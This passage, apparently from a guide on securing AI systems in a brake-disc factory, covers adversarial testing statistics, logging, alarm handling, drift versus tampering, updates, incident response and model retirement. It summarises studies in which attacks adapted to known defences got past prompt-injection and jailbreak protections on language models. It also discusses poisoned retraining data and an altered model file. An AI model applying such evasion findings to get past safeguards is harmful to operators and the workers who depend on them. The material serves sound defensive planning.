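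Later evidence is more reassuring. Helms, Salazar and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems*, scanned 38 devices on three test beds at US national laboratories. Only one malfunctioned, and a reboot fixed it. They conclude that active scanning is unlikely to harm energy systems, and note that purely passive listening misses idle devices. That conclusion seems too optimistic for a running factory. If each device has a one in 38 chance of malfunctioning, scanning 50 of them has a 74% chance of making at least one malfunction (1 − (37/38)⁵⁰), possibly the press controller.

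NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends running penetration tests on replicas or simulations, or during planned outages if testers need the real equipment. Duggan suggests less intrusive ways to get the same information, such as reading the records in network switches, tracing cables by hand and scanning a duplicate system. If a process can run manually, staff who can operate it that way must be present during any test.

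### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Earlier, we suggested comparing the background of System A's photographs with a reference picture at the start of each shift. A simple test is to move a lamp overnight and see whether the morning check detects the change. It probably would, but an attacker who knows the schedule can move the lamp five minutes after the check, and System A then works in bad light for nearly eight hours.

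In adaptive testing, the testers know how the defence works and design their attacks to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 12 published defences meant to protect language models from prompt injection or from users seeking forbidden answers. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

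Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Attacks on one defence that relied on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the check and 95% with full knowledge. Human testers did better than software, succeeding as a group in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

The percentages don't apply to cameras or hard limits, and the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But people testing System A could just as easily make the mistake of testing a defence only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

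If a supplier claims its product blocks 99% of attacks, the factory should ask who chose the attacks, whether the testers knew about the defence, and how long they could keep trying. If the supplier used only a fixed list of attacks, the 99% figure applies to that list and not to other attacks. The factory can still buy the product, but it should assume in its risk assessment that a determined attacker will get past the defence.

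A factory rarely has the skills to run adaptive tests itself. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard for AI security, requires developers to test before release and operators to test before deployment with the developers' support. It also recommends independent testers with relevant skills, though NIST acknowledges that independent experts in OT aren't always available. If the supplier won't share the model, testers can still use methods that require no knowledge of it, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* includes several. A pass is then weaker evidence that the defences hold, because an attacker who steals the model will know more than the testers did.

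### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack a system 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests this size would produce at least one success. The bound is roughly 3/*n* for *n* attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

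Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts a year has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the testers made ten stickers and photographed each one 30 times. If each sticker works in all of its photographs or in none, the 300 photographs count as only ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

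The biggest problem is that the bound applies only to the kind of attempts the testers made. For example, about one random pattern in 900 silences the simplified System B, so a test with 300 random patterns has a 72% chance of finding none that works. The testers would then correctly report a rate below 1%, but an attacker who knows the weights would succeed every time.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 AI models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. At a rate of 0.5%, a test with 300 independent attempts would find no successful attack 22% of the time. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running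 out of attacks that worked.

The participants knew more about each task than most real attackers would, and newer models may do better. Even so, if a factory tests System C with 300 false supplier bulletins and it gets a perfect score, the factory should continue to the next stage of testing rather than give the assistant more power.

### Two test reports for System A

The two invented reports below describe the same system.

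| | Weak report | Sound report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | System A resists adversarial attacks | Ten minutes beside the line is not enough to make System A pass more than 10% of defective discs |
| Attacker | Not stated | Has no login, but has a copy of the model and knows every defence |
| Method | A published attack, prepared for another model | A search for the most harmful change to the lamps, lens or background, followed by a count on 300 defective discs not used in the search |
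| Environment | Image files on a laptop | Real camera, edge device and PLC during a planned stoppage, in varied lighting |
| Measure of harm | Accuracy on 10,000 photographs | Defective discs that the PLC leaves on the conveyor |
| Pass mark | 99%, chosen after the test | 95% upper bound of no more than 10%, fixed before the test |
| Result | 99.1%: pass | 66 of 300 discs, or 22%: fail |
| Limits | None stated | No test of stolen logins or poisoned training data |

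The weak report's 99.1% could hide the 43 missed defects in the earlier example.

In the sound report, the testers get their result by moving a lamp just after the check at the start of the shift. The factory responds by having software compare the background in every photograph. The testers, who know about the new check, search again for attacks and try the best one on another 300 discs. It gets 12 discs (4%) through, with an upper bound of about 6%, so System A passes.

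## Monitoring, updating and responding to attacks in operation

System A passed its test during a planned stoppage. Once it is back in operation, lamps age, products change, suppliers send updates and attackers keep trying. When something looks wrong, staff need records that help them find the cause.

### What to record

Many plants don't keep the records needed to confirm an attack. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, 30% of the cases the security company Dragos responded to in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the necessary data. Fewer than 10% of OT networks have any monitoring.

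CISA and its partners recommend logging all of an AI system's operating data, and listing the components that depend on the AI as well as the AI itself. The brake-disc factory could record:

- each input, such as a photograph with the disc's serial number, or System B's 40 readings;
- each output, with its time, score and the alarm threshold in force;
- the model's version and hash;
- the account that acted, with a separate identity for each AI system;
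- every change to models, settings, permissions, sensors and lamps, and who made it;
- what the machine did next.

The last item is easy to forget. If System A's log shows "defective" and the PLC has no record of a rejection, the signal got lost or someone blocked it. For System C, the inputs include every document it retrieved, because any injected instruction would be in one of them.

Logged images are cheap to store. A greyscale photograph of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 0.26 megabytes uncompressed, so 10,000 a day add up to roughly one terabyte a year. The logs should go to a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let the edge device change old ones, so that an intruder on the device can't delete the evidence. Few people should be able to read the logs, because the logs contain the same process secrets as the training data.

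### 526 false alarms a year

Suppose System B, the press anomaly detector, judges one set of readings a minute, or 525,600 a year, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. That is about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If there is one real attack a year, lasting a single reading, and System B has a 90% chance of detecting it, then

share of alarms that are real attacks = 0.9 / (0.9 + 525.6) ≈ 0.17%

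Only about one alarm in 585 is an attack, although the detector is right 99.9% of the time on normal readings. One attack a year is also a pessimistic assumption. The factory's own estimate for suppressed press alarms was 0.005 a year, and at that rate the share would be about one in 117,000. (Some of the other alarms will be real faults, such as leaking seals, so System B can still be worth having.)

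Even perfect detection raises the share of alarms that are real attacks to only 0.19%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% helps more, raising the share to 1.7%, but almost every alarm is still false. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. At 20 minutes each, 526 false alarms also take 175 hours of a technician's time.

Combining signals can help much more. Suppose the factory adds a second detector with the same error rates, which monitors vibration through its own cable, and responds urgently only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, there is about one false double alarm every two years, and 61% of double alarms are real. But errors are rarely independent, because a cold start or a new batch of oil can cause false alarms in both detectors. If the second detector also raises an alarm during just 5% of the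 first one's false alarms, there are 26 false double alarms a year, and only 3% of double alarms are real. Requiring both alarms also means that the factory misses 19% of attacks instead of 10%, and that an attacker can prevent an urgent response by silencing only one detector.

Single alarms therefore still need a response, but a smaller one:

| Grade | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
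| Note | System B alone | A technician reads the press's mechanical gauge on the next round |
| Check | System B plus an independent signal, or an unexplained login | A technician and the security lead start investigating within 15 minutes |
| Stop | A hard limit or safety device trips, or someone sees danger | The press stops at once, whatever System B's output |

System B should not be able to stop the line by itself. If each false alarm stopped production for 20 minutes, the factory would lose 7.3 days a year. At €150,000 a day, that is €1.1 million, well above the €660,000 that all the attacks in the risk table would cost on average without any protection. An attacker could also stop the line at will by setting off the alarm.

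Evidence from real incidents also favours using several kinds of signal. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), as reported in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026), dedicated OT detection tools detected 38% of reported incidents, tools at the edge of the office network 31%, and human operators 20%. The SANS Institute sells security training, and some of the survey's sponsors sell such detection tools.

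A sudden drop in alarms can also be a warning sign. If a detector that normally raises ten false alarms a week raises none, it may have stopped receiving data, or someone may have changed its threshold. The factory can test the detector every morning by feeding it a recording of a leaking seal and confirming that the alarm sounds.

### Attack, wear or drift?

A model drifts when new data no longer resemble its training data, so it becomes less accurate although nobody has touched it. CISA and its partners recommend safe operating bounds that can reveal drift or a security problem, but they give no procedure for telling the two apart. For System B, staff could make these checks, which start with the quickest and the most important for safety:

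| Check | Suggests wear, process change or drift | Suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a mechanical gauge on the press | It agrees with the sensor | It disagrees, and the sensor works when tested |
| 2. Compare the PLC's readings with those System B received | They match | They differ |
| 3. Compare the model's hash, threshold and settings with the approved ones | They match | They differ, with no approved change |
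| 4. Read the maintenance and login records | New oil, a repair or a new type of disc explains the timing | An unexplained login came just before |
| 5. Run the stored readings through a clean copy of the model | The outputs are the same | The outputs differ |
| 6. Compare this month with the first month after installation | Related sensors changed together, as physics predicts | One sensor changed and the others contradict it |

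The operator checks the gauge first because it shows whether the press is in danger now. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs this way, against vibration, temperature or voltage readings and what they can sense themselves.

Check 6 uses the first month as its baseline because a patient attacker can imitate drift. In the earlier poisoning example, comparing with the previous week always shows a rise of 4 bar, but comparing with the first month shows a rise of 20 bar after five weeks.

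None of these checks is conclusive. If an attacker changes the pressure setting itself, the gauge and the sensor will agree, so staff should also compare the setting with the stored list. Sabotage that slowly wears out a valve may look exactly like normal wear. If staff can't explain a change that could injure someone, they should treat it as tampering until they find another cause.

### Updating without letting the attacker in

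Attackers now exploit flaws faster, partly because of AI, and factories can't patch them as quickly. If a factory press can be patched only during planned stoppages every 12 weeks, a newly published flaw will stay unpatched for six weeks on average. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the consultant Patrick Miller argues that control systems can't be patched "on a three-day clock" and that the only timeline their owners control is how long they leave equipment exposed to the internet.

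Rushing updates is also risky, because a faulty update can stop the press and retraining can bring in poisoned data. CISA and its partners still advise continually refining models with new plant data.

Until the next stoppage, the factory can protect the system in other ways. If the flaw is in the edge device's remote interface, it can block that interface at the firewall the same day and open it only for supervised maintenance. This doesn't work everywhere. The security specialist John Strand, whom The IT Nerd (2026) quotes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, objects that owners can't isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. A factory with such a machine may have to bring the stoppage forward, and should compare that cost with the expected loss from waiting.

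New models are less urgent than security fixes, so they can go through a staged release. For two weeks, the new version of System A could run on every photograph while the old version still controlled which discs were rejected. If their results differed on 0.5% of 140,000 discs, people would have 700 to inspect, about four hours' work at 20 seconds each. The company could then use the new model in one plant before the other four. Neither stage would reveal a hidden trigger that nobody had used yet.

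Staff could quarantine System B's retraining data for a month. If they discover an intrusion during that time, they can discard the affected readings before the model learns from them. The drawback is that the detector would always lag a month behind changes in the press.

Checking signatures doesn't block an old model with a known weakness, because its signature is still valid. The edge device should therefore accept only the current version and one named earlier version. The factory should keep that earlier version with its threshold and settings, and practise restoring it. Model and software updates should be separate, so that restoring an older model doesn't undo a software security fix.

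### Responding to suspected tampering

On a Friday at 9 a.m., a technician's daily sample contains several cracked discs that System A passed. The hash of the model on the edge device doesn't match the approved one, and the log shows that the file changed on Tuesday at 9 a.m.

1. **Make the process safe.** The shift manager stops all deliveries and closes remote connections. Technicians check the press at its own gauges, since the intruder may have reached it too. If they had any doubt about it, they would stop it with its own controls.
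2. **Switch to the fallback.** Staff disconnect System A from the PLC and inspect discs by hand, at half the normal output.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** They unplug the edge device's network cable but leave the power on, because switching it off would erase its memory. A specialist copies the memory and storage. Staff note who handled the device and when, and suspend retraining and the automatic deletion of logs.
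4. **Check products already made.** The line has made 30,000 discs since Tuesday morning. Staff hold those still in the warehouse, run a clean model on all 30,000 photographs and give customers the serial numbers of suspect discs. They also compare some discs with their photographs, in case the intruder altered those.
5. **Restore.** The integrator rebuilds a spare device from clean copies, closes the way in and replaces every login that the intruder could have seen. The restored system must pass its reference tests before the plant manager approves it.
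6. **Report.** The factory completes its reports to the authorities and informs the supplier, whose other customers may have the same altered model.

The full report comes last because it can't be completed until the facts are known. But under NIS2 the factory must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, so one person should start on the report while the others work on the line.

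In the fourth step, without the log's record of when the file changed, the factory might have to go back to the last time someone verified the model. If that was at the last retraining, six months ago, about 1.8 million discs would be suspect.

Closing connections quickly requires a plan made in advance. The method in ASD's ACSC's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance published by Australia's cybersecurity agency, starts with identifying vital systems and ends with creating and testing an isolation plan. ASD's ACSC's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages critical infrastructure operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months without losing critical services. A brake-disc factory hardly needs three months, but its operators should know how long the line can run without the office network before, for example, there are no more orders to process or labels to print.

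Restoring usually takes longest. According to Hinton, 31% of ransomware incidents in the SANS survey kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. The factory may therefore be too optimistic in assuming an eight-day stoppage, although some of the systems in the survey may have been less important than a whole line. A 30-day stoppage would cost €4.8 million instead of €1.5 million.

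### Can the staff still do it by hand?

In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, Zorz (2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in the SANS survey said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they could partially do so, and 40% did not know.

The question was about losing central control systems, so these figures don't show that AI has eroded manual skills. Running a whole plant without central control is also harder than inspecting discs without System A. The most useful figure is probably the 40% who did not know, because they could find out by holding a rehearsal. Sixteen percent of respondents had never formally tested their plans for recovering from an attack.

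SANS also asked a smaller group of senior executives what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, and 62% expected it to do so temporarily and by hand. Plant managers and frontline operators would have to inspect the discs, yet only 58% of the leaders' drill programmes require them to attend, compared with 83% for IT security staff.

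Regular testing is associated with faster expected recovery. Among organisations that test at least yearly and include control systems in their recovery plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are estimates, and the gap may partly reflect better-run companies testing more. SANS recommends yearly tests with the operators who would run the plant by hand (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

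A full rehearsal, with one eight-hour shift at half output, costs the factory about 1,667 discs, or €25,000 in lost margin. The factory could hold one a year and practise more often with System A running and staff inspecting the same discs by hand. Supervisors could slip in marked defective discs to see how many the staff find. At least one rehearsal should take place at night and without the most experienced inspector, since 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

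### When to assess the risk again

Besides the technical changes that end the plant manager's approval early, such as a new type of model or a new connection, several events should trigger a new assessment:

- a new tool or a new use, especially if advice starts to control a machine;
- a change to the press, the products or the safety devices that could make an attack more harmful;
- a new owner, hosting location or end of support at a supplier;
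- a published flaw or attack that defeats a measure the factory relies on;
- an incident or near miss, including one at another plant with the same model;
- a failed test or rehearsal.

The new assessment can be limited to what changed. A routine retraining of System A, with the same kind of data and the same permissions, needs only the usual tests. If every retraining required a full assessment, staff would soon avoid reporting changes.

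### Retiring a model

A retired model can be dangerous because its accounts may still work and attackers may be able to learn from its file how to fool its successor. Before switching it off, the factory should find out which other systems use its outputs. Staff then delete its accounts and keys, close its firewall openings and remove it from the list of versions that edge devices accept. They erase copies from devices, laptops and the shared model store, and ask the supplier to delete its copies. A discarded edge device needs the same treatment before anyone sells or recycles it.

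The factory should keep one encrypted copy of the old model offline, with its hash, test results and logs, for as long as customers could make claims about discs the model inspected. If a disc fails years later, engineers can run the model on the disc's stored photograph and check whether it gives the result in the log.

Sometimes a supplier disappears and forces the decision. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents expected the loss of their main automation vendor to halt their operations within a year, and only 10% thought they could carry on indefinitely. The contract for System A should therefore also specify whether the model will still run if the supplier's licence server shuts down.
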